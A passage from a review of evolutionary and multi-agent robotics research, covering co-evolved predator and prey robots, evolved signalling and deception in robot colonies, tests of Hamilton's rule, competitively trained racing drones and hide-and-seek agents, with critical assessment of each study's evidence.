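3. For each training opponent, choose the predator that does best against it.
4. Evolve these ten predators for 100 generations. In each generation, every predator produces one mutated offspring, which replaces it if it does at least as well against the ten training opponents.
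5. Put the ten evolved predators together with the original 80 and rank all 90 by their results against all 80 prey. Success against stronger prey counts for more. Keep the best 80.
6. Choose new groups and repeat. After every 500 generations, swap roles so that the other species evolves.

Suppose a predator originally scores 0.5 against all the prey. After 100 generations, it scores 0.7 against the ten training opponents but only 0.4 against the 70 others. Its average is now (10 × 0.7 + 70 × 0.4) / 80, or about 0.44, so it ranks below its original version if we ignore the extra weight for strong opponents.

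Simione and Nolfi ran the algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. In the last generation, predators scored about 0.25 against current prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey scored about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The final predators had therefore improved a lot, even though they scored low against current prey.

The robots also made global progress, measured by matches against opponents from the last generation. Predators continued to improve significantly on their distant ancestors until about generation 80,000, and prey until about generation 120,000. A basic version of co-evolution, in which all the robots evolved against all their opponents and none were held back, showed neither historical nor global progress. The generalist robots did better in matches against robots from the basic version.

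A third version also held opponents back, but it chose the ten with the highest average scores and ignored opponents' strength in the final ranking. It also produced long-term progress, but its robots were not as good. Choosing varied opponents and rewarding success against strong ones therefore seems to help, though neither was necessary for long-term progress.

The comparison with basic co-evolution shows less clearly why the filter worked. The generalist algorithm changes only ten members of a population at a time, whereas the basic version evolves all 80. Slower change might itself preserve old strategies that the population would otherwise lose. A version that evolved ten robots at a time but kept them without testing them on the other 70 opponents would help to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of slower change.

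Simione and Nolfi also repeated the experiment with an obstacle that could hide the robots from each other. The two filtering methods again produced progress at a similar rate, and basic co-evolution again did not. Richer surroundings made little difference here, but the researchers added only one obstacle and also changed the predators' top speed.

### Better performance with and without more complex behaviour

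To find out whether the robots' behaviour became more complex, Simione and Nolfi measured how much their movements changed from one moment to the next:

c = Σ (|vₜ − vₜ₋₁| + |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|) / 2s

Here v and r are the forward and turning speeds that the controller requests, and s is the number of time steps. A robot that drives in a steady circle scores almost zero because neither speed changes after it starts. A robot whose forward speed changes by 0.2 and whose turning speed changes by 0.4 at every step scores 0.3.

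Complexity increased significantly until about generation 90,000 with the generalist algorithm, but did not increase under basic co-evolution. In videos of the most complex encounters, predators suddenly reverse to block prey that keep trying new escape routes. The final prey could drive forwards and backwards and choose the better direction for the situation.

Performance and complexity rose together for much of the experiment. Their correlation was 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey, but any two quantities that rise over the same period tend to correlate. The prey also kept improving against the final predators for about 30,000 generations after complexity had stopped rising significantly. Simione and Nolfi conclude that a change that improves performance can make behaviour more complex, less complex or neither. Increases in complexity were more common than decreases over the whole experiment.

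The measure has a similar weakness to neural entropy, because a robot that jerked about at random would score highly. Simione and Nolfi accept that it is not a general measure of complexity but consider it suitable for these simple two-wheeled robots. They also measured each generation against its own opponents, so later predators may have changed direction more often only because later prey dodged more. Testing early and late predators against the same prey would show how much of the increase came from the predators themselves.

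The controller's size was fixed throughout, so any additional complexity had to come from better use of the same network. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, removed this restriction by letting the neural networks of duelling robots grow as they evolved. They argue that adding structure lets evolution elaborate on existing solutions as well as discover new ones. This might reduce the need to discard an old strategy to find a better one.

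### Four methods compared over long runs

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared the generalist algorithm with three methods based on archives. Each method ran ten times, for 75 billion simulated time steps per run. That total included the steps the generalist algorithm spent testing robots on additional opponents, so that algorithm had no advantage in computing time.

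The robots and arena were similar to those used in 2019, but the controllers had 25 internal units with a built-in memory. A more advanced evolutionary algorithm tests 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, estimates from their scores which direction of change is best, and changes the parent in that direction. It also carries over some momentum from earlier changes, which may help robots stay effective against opponents from previous generations.

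To compare the final robots, Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run. They then tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. This gave every champion mostly unfamiliar opponents:

| Method | Source of opponents | Average predator score | Average prey score | Improved in every phase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | All past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 | No |
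| Maxsolve* | Past champions, with consistently weaker ones removed | 0.335 | 0.552 | No |
| Archive* | Past champions of ten populations that share an archive | 0.415 | 0.613 | No |
| Generalist | Current opponents, with some held back for validation | 0.572 | 0.720 | Yes |

The generalist champions did significantly better than all the others. Every method had the same number of time steps, so the generalist algorithm progressed fastest overall. The shared archive also did significantly better than the simple archive, probably because ten separate populations supplied more varied opponents. Removing weaker champions from a single archive made no significant difference.

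Nolfi and Pagliuca report that all four methods led to global progress in the long term, but only the generalist algorithm produced it throughout evolution. When they divided each run into ten phases, robots from later phases usually did better than earlier ones under every method. With the three archive methods, however, robots retrogressed in some phases, meaning that they got worse against past or future opponents. These setbacks were less common than improvements, so the robots still progressed overall. Averaged over ten runs, only the generalist robots improved in every phase.

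Matches between the final robots and their past opponents show the same pattern. If progress is steady, opponents should be easier to beat the further back they come from. This held for the generalist robots back to the first generation. For robots from the simple archive and Maxsolve*, it held only over the last four phases. For those from the shared archive, it held over the last three phases for predators and the last five for prey.

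These results are more favourable to archives than those of 1998, when robots evolved with an archive sometimes lost to robots evolved without one. But the later study used different controllers, a different evolutionary algorithm and much longer runs, and it did not include basic co-evolution, so it doesn't show whether the archives caused the progress. It also had no robots evolved alone or against a fixed opponent, so it compares the benefits of different opponents without measuring how much robots gain from having opponents at all.

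The best robots could handle a wide range of unfamiliar opponents. Two of the generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods, and two of the generalist prey did equally well against the predators. Generalist robots were also more likely to be able to drive in both directions and switch between them as needed. They still had weaknesses. One generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

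## Cooperation and signalling in evolved robot groups

Members of a group usually share some interests and compete over others, whereas a predator gains only when its prey loses. Experimenters can set the balance between cooperation and competition by choosing how closely related the robots are and whether selection is based on individual or group success. Groups are therefore useful for studying signals, which can help or mislead the robots that receive them.

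Experimenters can study signalling by comparing groups that can signal with groups of the same size whose signals have been disabled. Comparing these groups with solitary robots would show little, because a lone robot has nobody to signal to. The comparison between groups measures the effect of communication within a group, but not the effect of living in a group rather than alone. Experimenters can also compare groups that evolve under different kinds of selection to find out when living in a group leads to cooperation.

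### Food, poison and a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues made both comparisons in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). They simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena 3 metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light visible throughout the arena, so a robot had to drive onto the paper disc underneath to tell them apart. The disc was grey for food and black for poison. A robot gained a point for each 50 milliseconds it spent at the food and lost one for each 50 milliseconds at the poison.

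Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy, but a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place there, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away. The controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for the motors and one for the light. Robots earned no points for using the light.

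The researchers varied two things:

- **Relatedness:** A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots.
- **Level of selection:** Under individual selection, the 200 robots with the highest scores became the parents of the next generation. Under colony selection, the parents were all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies, whatever their own scores.

They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, then did the same with the blue lights disabled.

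| Colony members | Selection | Colony's score compared with lights disabled | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Higher | Honest |
| Clones | Individuals | Higher | Honest |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Higher | Honest |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower | Misleading |

Robots without lights also evolved to find the food, and more than half of them reached it within 30 seconds. Honest signals therefore improved the robots' ability to find food but were not necessary for it.

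The honest signals took two forms. In 12 of the 20 runs with clones and colony selection, robots lit up near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these runs blue light repelled them. Colonies that signalled near food scored about 32 per cent more on average than those that signalled near poison (259.6 against 197.0). This is probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when the crowd hides the red light.

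None of the eight poison-signalling populations switched to the better system, signalling near food, in the last 200 generations. If robots avoid blue light, a mutation that makes them signal near food drives their colony away from the food, so the signal and the response would have to change together. A few populations did switch in the other two honest conditions. Robots there signalled only about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82 per cent under colony selection with clones, so they lost less by abandoning the old system.

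When unrelated robots evolved under individual selection, they tended to light up far from the food, but blue light still attracted them in 17 of the 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, so most of the blue light came from robots crowded around the food, and robots evolved to approach blue light. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away. This kind of deception requires only a few connection strengths that raise a robot's own score at others' expense, without any intention to deceive.

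The robots had the same bodies, controllers, task and opportunity to signal in all four conditions. Whether communication helped the colony depended on relatedness and selection.

### Robots that concealed their food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this conflict more closely, using unrelated robots and individual selection. In one experiment, they forced the robots to flash at random. As more robots found the food and stayed there, the blue light became concentrated around it. The light was a cue, a by-product of behaviour that others can use, rather than a signal, which evolution has shaped to control the information others receive. The robots became significantly attracted to the light after generation 9.

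To measure how much the light revealed about the food's direction, the researchers divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. They recorded how often the food was in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, and calculated

I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

where H is the entropy of the four shares and Hmax is the entropy when all four are equal. If the food is in the brightest quarter half the time, in the next a quarter of the time and in each of the others an eighth of the time, H is 1.75 bits. Hmax is 2 bits, so I is 0.125.

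In another experiment, the researchers let the timing of the robots' flashes evolve. Information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply as the robots evolved to keep their lights off, especially near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food.

The robots never completely stopped revealing the food. About 11 per cent of them still lit up more than half the time they were near it, and blue light remained slightly attractive to the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that when the light reveals less, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by leaving its light on. Mutation can then restore the behaviour about as fast as selection removes it. The evidence for this explanation is modest, because the correlation between attraction to light and selection against lighting up averaged only 0.13 and was significant in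 11 of the 20 runs.

Robots also varied more in their response to blue light when signalling could evolve than when flashing was random. The researchers attribute this variety to weaker selection, though an observer might count it as richer social behaviour. The differences survived because they hardly affected the robots' scores.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why relatedness matters. A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread, even at a cost to that carrier, if those who benefit are likely to carry it too. Hamilton's rule states that helping will spread when

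rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper's fitness, b is the benefit to the fitness of those it helps, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more genetically alike they are than random members of the population. Suppose a robot gives up 1 unit of fitness to give others 3 units. If r is 0.5, rb is 1.5, which is more than the cost, so helping spreads. If r is 0.25, rb is 0.75, which is less than the cost, so helping declines. The threshold is r = c/b, which here is one third.

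Costs and benefits are hard to measure in wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) tested Hamilton's rule on birds that help to raise others' young in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, and noted that few studies had tested it in cooperatively breeding vertebrates. With robots, experimenters can set the costs and benefits themselves.

Floreano and Keller describe an earlier robot experiment that tested the general idea. A robot that pushed a small token to a wall earned 1 point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push but earned 1 point for each of the ten robots in the group. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones. According to Winfield, robots also evolved to cooperate when there were only large tokens, since they had no better way to score.

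Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the exact threshold that Hamilton's rule sets for altruism to evolve. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot either kept a reward of c for each item it delivered or gave it up so that the other seven shared a reward of b. One output of the robot's neural network determined which it did.

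The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. In a group with three robots of one type, three of another and two of a third, the chance that two randomly chosen members are clones is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 0.25. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each combination, or 500 in total.

The rule predicted the outcome in every combination. Most robots shared when r was greater than c/b, and few did when r was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither choice. Sharing then averaged about 50 per cent, its starting level, but individual populations drifted to very different levels.

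This test was demanding because simple versions of the theory assume that mutations have small effects, and over 40 per cent of the mutations the researchers tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. It was easy in another respect, because the value of sharing did not depend on whether others shared too. Waibel and colleagues point out that such dependence is common in nature. Pushing the large tokens also involves this dependence, since a robot that pushes one alone achieves nothing.

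The altruistic robots could not recognize relatives or remember past encounters, and changing one output of a small network was enough to produce cooperation. Cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

### How a signal acquires a use

*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) describes the main obstacle to evolving communication as the fact that signals and responses are useless without each other, so evolution may discard whichever appears first. The robots with blue lights avoided this problem because they crowded around the food, which made even random flashes a clue to its location.

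In *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, Marocco and Nolfi studied a task in which several signals evolved. Teams of four cloned robots had to find two target areas and divide themselves equally between them. A team gained 0.25 points for each robot in a target area but lost 1 point for every robot beyond two in the same area. Each robot constantly emitted a value between 0 and 1, which others could detect from up to a metre away. The researchers evolved robots with and without two internal neurons that gave them a form of memory.

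The best team with memory used about five signals. The researchers tested what the main ones did by preventing the robots from detecting them:

| Sender's situation | Signal | What the researchers measured | Signals detected | Signals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, near other searchers | Varies around 0.33 | Time until the first robot reached a target area | 5.9 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
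| Alone in a target area | About 0.85 | Trials in which a second robot joined it | 97% | 75% |
| Sharing a target area | Varies around 0.57 | Trials in which a third robot entered | 2% | 83% |
| Sharing an area with two others | Varies, with a different rhythm | Trials in which one of the three left | 85% | 3% |

Marocco and Nolfi suggest that individual skills and signals made each other useful as they evolved. The likely sequence is:

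1. Robots evolve to find a target area and stay there. This requires no communication, but it means that a signal from a robot in the area can reveal where the area is.
2. Robots that approach this signal find the area more often, so attraction to it spreads.
3. Attraction sometimes brings a third robot, which costs the team a point. It now helps if two robots together emit a different signal and others avoid it.
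4. Once robots can avoid full areas, searching faster becomes more useful, because it no longer leads to overcrowding.

The researchers have some evidence for the last step. When they blocked the signals, robots with memory still found the target areas faster than those without it. All four robots with memory were in target areas 44 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for robots without memory. But they did not score significantly higher, because they often crowded into the same area. Their faster search improved the score only when they could also signal.

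Neither robot can sense how many robots are in a shared area, so the signal from that area contains information that neither has alone. Each robot's signal suppresses the other's, and both robots turn on the spot, so the signals rise and fall. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a steady signal, the team scored lower at all ten signal strengths tested. The useful activity depended on interaction, as it did in the sound-coupled discs evolved for entropy.

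But when the researchers blocked these robots' signals, they scored about as well as robots that had evolved without signals. Marocco and Nolfi explain that a robot was often out of range of the others, so selection preserved skills that worked without help. The argument that partners make individual ability unnecessary may therefore apply only when the partners are always available.

### A signal moved from two dimensions to three

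A signal may also depend on the world in which it evolved. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) moved two controllers that had evolved together in a flat simulation into a three-dimensional one with friction, inertia and realistic collisions. The robots had to reach food among obstacles, and each could signal to the other. Montes-Gonzalez adapted the controllers' inputs and outputs to the new simulation but did not retrain the networks.

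Success required both robots to come within 8 centimetres of the food, and they never managed this in 30 runs with different starting positions. Robot B never came closer than about 20 centimetres. Robot A reached the food once, but its recorded scores imply that it came within a centimetre of the threshold in seven other runs, so it kept more of its ability to approach food than the count of successes suggests.

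To test whether B lacked information, Montes-Gonzalez sometimes gave it the direction of the signalling robot in place of the direction of the food. With this change, B came closer to the food in seven of the 30 runs, stayed farther away in four, and came equally close in the other 19. In its two best runs it came within about 8.5 centimetres, which still did not count as reaching the food. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the signal still affected behaviour but no longer produced successful coordination, probably because B could not navigate well enough under the new physics.

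B's changes of course show that it could use the added direction, but they are weak evidence that the original signal survived. The study did not record when the robots signalled in this test or include a condition with signalling disabled. It also did not report how well the same pair performed in the flat world, so the size of the loss is unknown. Both robots normally received the food's direction as an input, so they may not have needed signals to find it.

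Evolved communication can still work in a new setting. Floreano and colleagues transferred their evolved controllers to physical robots, which behaved like the simulated ones. But their simulator modelled the physical robots' movements accurately, whereas the flat world lacked much of the physics of the three-dimensional one.

### Sociable and aggressive colonies

All the robots with blue lights started with the same opportunity to signal, and selection determined how they used it. Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues (2026), in *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches*, instead set the robots' initial sociability themselves. They simulated two nests of 25 robots that collected food from the surrounding area. A sociable robot initially accepted 90 per cent of other robots' attempts to communicate, and an aggressive one accepted 10 per cent. A robot that refused drove the other back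 to its nest.

When a robot accepted, the two played a naming game. The sender offered a word, and the game succeeded if the receiver already knew it. Success made the two more willing to communicate again, and failure made them less willing. Each robot remembered its last ten games with every partner but could not tell which nest a partner came from. The words served only as a sign of familiarity, since they did not refer to food or anything else.

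The researchers varied the amount of food and how widely it was scattered, and ran each setup 100 times. When both nests had the same temperament, sociable colonies generally collected more food than aggressive ones, especially if food was abundant. Aggressive robots lost time because they kept driving their own nestmates home. The gap narrowed as they learned to accept one another.

When a sociable colony lived near an aggressive one and food was abundant, the sociable robots usually did better at first, except where the food was concentrated at two points. The aggressive robots later became friendly with their nestmates but still drove outsiders away, which gave them their own territory. This helped them most when food was scarce and concentrated, because it was easiest to guard then.

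The robots changed within their lifetimes and did not reproduce, so the study shows how well different temperaments performed but not which would evolve. Some of the results follow from the rules the researchers chose. For example, a failed game made robots less willing to communicate, but an attack did not. Miletitch and colleagues acknowledge that if attacks had this effect, the aggressive robots could not have become friendly even with their nestmates. An evolutionary version could let robots inherit their initial sociability and reproduce according to how much food they collected. The success of the territorial colonies suggests that selection would not always favour sociability.

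### How far cooperation has progressed

In their 2018 review, Bredeche and colleagues concluded that embodied evolution, in which robots exchange and select genomes among themselves while they work, had produced only simple cooperation and division of labour. This conclusion does not cover the experiments with blue lights or target areas, in which a central program chose the parents, or the more elaborate teamwork of agents trained by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek.

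The review also gives some reasons for the limited progress. Cooperation evolved easily in populations with one type of genome, but genetically distinct specialists evolved only under very particular conditions. In all the studies with a set task, each robot also judged its own performance independently of the others, but a robot that scores well may not be helping the group. For instance, if every robot goes to the largest patch of food, the group may collect less than if they spread out.

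This problem remained in 2025. In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau, Bredeche and colleagues (2025) explain that measuring a robot's exact contribution generally means comparing the group's performance with and without it, for every possible set of teammates. The number of possible groups doubles with each additional robot, from 1,024 for ten robots to more than a million for 20. Using clones avoids the problem because the experimenter can score the whole group, but this requires a central program to choose the parents. Communication could help robots estimate their own contributions, but if their interests conflict, it may evolve to serve individuals at the group's expense, as the blue lights did.

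Other researchers have studied what signals can convey and how specialization arises. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* examines how simulated robots evolve to communicate about food that is out of sight, as honeybees do when they dance. *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares how much evaluation it takes to evolve specialists and to evolve robots that do the whole job. It describes an earlier experiment by Ferrante and colleagues in which cloned robots evolved to divide the work of transporting objects in an environment where a slope made transport faster. Those robots started with simple behaviours designed by the researchers, so evolution had to combine and coordinate these behaviours but did not have to create them.

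## Robots that learn with opponents or partners compared with robots that learn alone

The agents in this section learn by reinforcement, whereas the signalling robots inherited their behaviour from selected parents. Many of these agents learn through self-play, which makes it easy to train agents together on a very large scale. Few experimenters also train an agent alone for comparison, because most want to build a good driver or player rather than measure the effect of training with others. A study of racing drones did make this comparison.

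### One or two drones, with two kinds of reward

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained 32-gram drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates, then raced them in the real world without further training. Each drone's neural network receives the drone's velocity and orientation, the positions of the next two gates, and the opponent's position and velocity. The network sets the drone's thrust and how fast it rotates around each axis.

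The researchers trained drones alone or in pairs, with one of two rewards. The dense reward, which is standard in drone racing, arrives at every time step:

reward = previous distance to the next gate − current distance to it

A drone earns 0.1 for moving from 3 metres away to 2.9, and loses 0.1 for moving from 3 metres to 3.1. Drones that trained in pairs with this reward also earned points for gaining ground on a nearby opponent.

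Under the sparse reward, a drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and a 50-point bonus for completing a lap in the lead. It loses points for crashing and for rotating fast, but the reward doesn't specify a route. On one track, which has six gate passes per lap, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points per lap before deductions, and one that follows throughout earns 30.

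There were two tracks, a figure of eight and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The researchers tested the solo drones on each track in 50 runs of three laps:

| Track | Dense reward: runs completed | Dense reward: lap time | Sparse reward: runs completed | Sparse reward: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | No laps completed | 98% | 5.72 s |
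| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | No laps completed | 0% | 10.08 s, from a few single laps |

The dense reward produced faster drones on the clear tracks but failed completely when there were obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues had placed the obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the dense reward penalizes flying away. The detour hardly lowers the total reward, but a drone has to take the loss before it can learn that a gain follows. For example, a drone that starts 4 metres from a gate, backs off to 5 metres and then flies through it loses 1 point and gains 5, for the same total of 4 as a direct flight.

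On the figure-of-eight track, changing the reward solved this problem without an opponent. On the complex track with obstacles, no drone trained alone could finish three laps with either reward.

### What the races show

In simulated races against the other three kinds of drone, drones trained in pairs with the sparse reward won 91.17 per cent of the time on average. The races covered all four tracks, with 50 races per pairing. When the tracks had no obstacles, these drones beat the solo drones trained with the dense reward in every race on the figure of eight and in 84 per cent of races on the complex track.

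Training in pairs improved the drones' performance only with the sparse reward. With the dense reward, drones trained in pairs often lost more races than drones trained alone, and they still failed when there were obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the reward for progress and the reward for overtaking were hard to balance.

The 91 per cent average is inflated by five of the 12 pairings, which were against drones that could not finish the course. Even if the sparse-reward pairs won all of those races, they won about 85 per cent in the other seven pairings, still a clear advantage. They did worst on the figure of eight against solo drones with the sparse reward, winning 62 per cent. This pairing is also the most direct test of the effect of training with another drone, because the opponents had the same reward and differed only in having trained alone. The researchers attribute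 the lower win rate to collisions and to erratic flying that the winning drone had not met in training.

Drones that have met an opponent before also have an advantage in races, because a solo drone has never had to avoid another drone and one collision can end its race. Timing every drone on an empty track would be fairer, but Pasumarti and colleagues did this only for the solo drones. The nearest substitute is a set of flights by the jointly trained drone on the complex track after its opponent had crashed. It averaged 5.3 metres per second in these flights, compared with 5.9 against an active opponent. On the same track with no opponent, the solo drones averaged 5.0 with the dense reward and 4.3 with the sparse one. The jointly trained drone therefore seems to have kept some of its speed when it had nobody to race, although these flights were illustrations rather than a series of timed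 runs.

Results on the complex track with obstacles are better evidence of individual ability. A drone had to complete three laps to win, so the jointly trained drone must have found a way around the track that neither kind of solo drone could fly reliably. Pasumarti and colleagues say competition led the drones to try a wider range of behaviour during training.

The size of this benefit is uncertain for two reasons. Each joint run produced two drones, and the researchers kept the one that earned more reward, whereas a solo run produced only one. Training two solo drones and keeping the better one would have removed this advantage. The researchers also do not report how many flights each drone trained on, so we cannot tell whether total experience was equal. Each drone in a pair had its own network and learned from its own flights, so a joint run of the same length would give each drone as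 much experience as a solo drone but use twice as many flights overall.

An opponent also changes what the sparse reward encourages. A drone flying alone is presumably always in the lead, so it earns full points at every gate however slowly it flies. Speed helps only because the drone earns the points sooner and can pass more gates in the time available. With an opponent, a slow drone loses half the points for each gate and the whole lap bonus. The experimenters could have created similar pressure by racing each solo drone against a recording of its own best lap, like the ghost partners in the pair experiments. This would show whether the drones needed an opponent that responded to them or only a time to beat.

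### From simulation to real drones

The jointly trained drones also transferred better from simulation to the real world. Their average real-world speed differed from their simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for solo drones trained with the dense reward, and they crashed less often. They were the only drones to complete the figure of eight with obstacles in the real world. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent exposes a learner to a wider range of difficult situations, much as deliberately varying the simulation does.

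But the drones whose speeds were compared differed both in their reward and in whether they trained alone or in pairs. Drones trained in pairs with the dense reward transferred badly to the real world, where they consistently lost to the solo drones, so training with an opponent does not by itself improve transfer.

The real-world contests also had only three races per pairing. If two drones were equally good and every race had a winner, a given one would win all three races one time in eight. On the real complex track, the jointly trained drone beat the solo drone with the dense reward twice, and a collision made the third race a draw. On the real figure of eight, these two kinds of drone had the same average win rate over all their opponents, although the jointly trained one did better when they raced each other.

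The jointly trained drone hurt its record by drawing all three races against the weakest opponent, the one from the dense-reward pairs. It crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once when both drones rushed for the same gate. The robots that evolved to find a partner on a ring also did worse with unfamiliar partners. Training with one opponent can make a drone faster but leave it unprepared for an opponent that flies badly.

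### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on learning among opponents, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

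Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of it. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but both learned to use them:

| Stage | What changed | Episodes of training so far |
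|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
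| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but in a fifth, agents exploited a quirk of the simulation that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

The order of the stages fits the idea of an autocurriculum, because each new strategy countered the one before it. The hiders also kept much of what they had learned, whereas the predator and prey robots of 1998 repeatedly abandoned one strategy for another. In the last stage, the hiders still built shelters but secured the ramps and boxes first. Baker and colleagues nevertheless thought the game was unlikely to produce a seventh stage.

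The agents' behavior depended on the arena as well as on their opponents, because they could create new problems for one another only when it contained suitable materials. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for running away behind a box. Changing the number of long boxes or the rules for locking could greatly increase the training required.

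### Curious agents and tests on new tasks

Hide-and-seek needs more than one player, so Baker and colleagues could not use it to train an agent alone. Instead, they trained other agents to be curious. In the simplest version, the computer counted how often an agent had reached each state and rewarded it for reaching rare ones.

The results depended on which features of the world a state included. When a state included only the positions of the boxes, a single curious agent learned to move around the arena and push the boxes. When it also included their rotation and speed, the agent moved the boxes much less, probably because small changes were enough to produce a new state. Curious agents in groups of up to three, rewarded for new states of the whole scene, also moved the boxes little. Baker and colleagues concluded that an experimenter has to choose the interesting features for curious agents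 but not for competing ones.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other agents, because the curious agents had a different reward and some of them also trained with others. A solitary agent with a goal that required building might also have learned to use boxes. The drone study isolates the effect better, because the solo and paired drones had the same sparse reward.

To test whether hide-and-seek had produced more general abilities, the researchers retrained the players on five new tasks and compared them with agents first trained on curiosity and agents with no previous training.

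| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek players |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went behind a wall on each side | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes have to be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
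| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek players therefore did better on three of the five tests, by small margins. They had built shelters in millions of games, but this did not help them learn to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the players' skills were closely tied to the rest of the game, so retraining could reuse the network's way of recognizing objects but not the skills. They also tested players from different stages of training. Those from later stages did better on the tests of memory and navigation, but their performance on the building tasks did not follow their progress in the game.

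The hide-and-seek players had far more total experience than the agents without previous training, so any advantage over those agents might come from more practice in the arena rather than from having opponents. The curious agents are a better comparison, and the hide-and-seek players beat them only slightly on three tests and lost to them on one.

### Learning beside experts and then working alone

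Agents can learn from each other's example as well as by competing. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) trained novices in a simple grid world, either alone or alongside experts. The agents had no physical bodies to control, but the researchers also tested some novices after removing the experts, which few studies of joint training do.

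In the main task, agents had to visit three identical tiles repeatedly in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. The first tile was always worth 1 point. Each later tile was worth 1 point in the right order and cost 1.5 points in the wrong order. After the first tile, a guess has an even chance of being right, so its expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

A skilled agent should still guess, because one guess reveals the order and every later visit can then earn a point. An agent that has not learned to use this information only loses points by guessing. All the agents that trained alone learned to visit one tile and stop.

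At first, novices that used a standard learning algorithm also stopped after one tile, even though experts were solving the task in front of them. Ndousse and colleagues explain this with the example of a locked door. A novice sees an expert open the door but never gets through it, so it earns no reward. The algorithm multiplies each update by the reward that follows, so the update is zero and the novice learns nothing from what it saw.

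The researchers solved this by also training the novices to predict what they would see next. If an expert does something unexpected, the prediction is wrong, and the novice's network changes even without a reward. With this addition, most of the novices that trained beside experts learned the task, and most ended up scoring higher than the experts. They let an expert find the right order and incur the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it. Agents that trained alone still failed, even with the same addition.

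This strategy depends on having an expert to follow. In one run, Ndousse and colleagues periodically tested a novice alone during its training. It could solve the task at first, but after about 500,000 episodes it had begun to rely on the experts. Its solo performance fell, and it stopped exploring when no expert was present. This supports the argument that dependable partners can make individual ability unnecessary.

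The researchers then repeated the later part of this run, but this time the novice was alone in 75 per cent of episodes and with experts in the other 25 per cent. This novice kept its solo ability and could still learn from experts when they were present. When tested alone, it did better than agents that had always trained alone.

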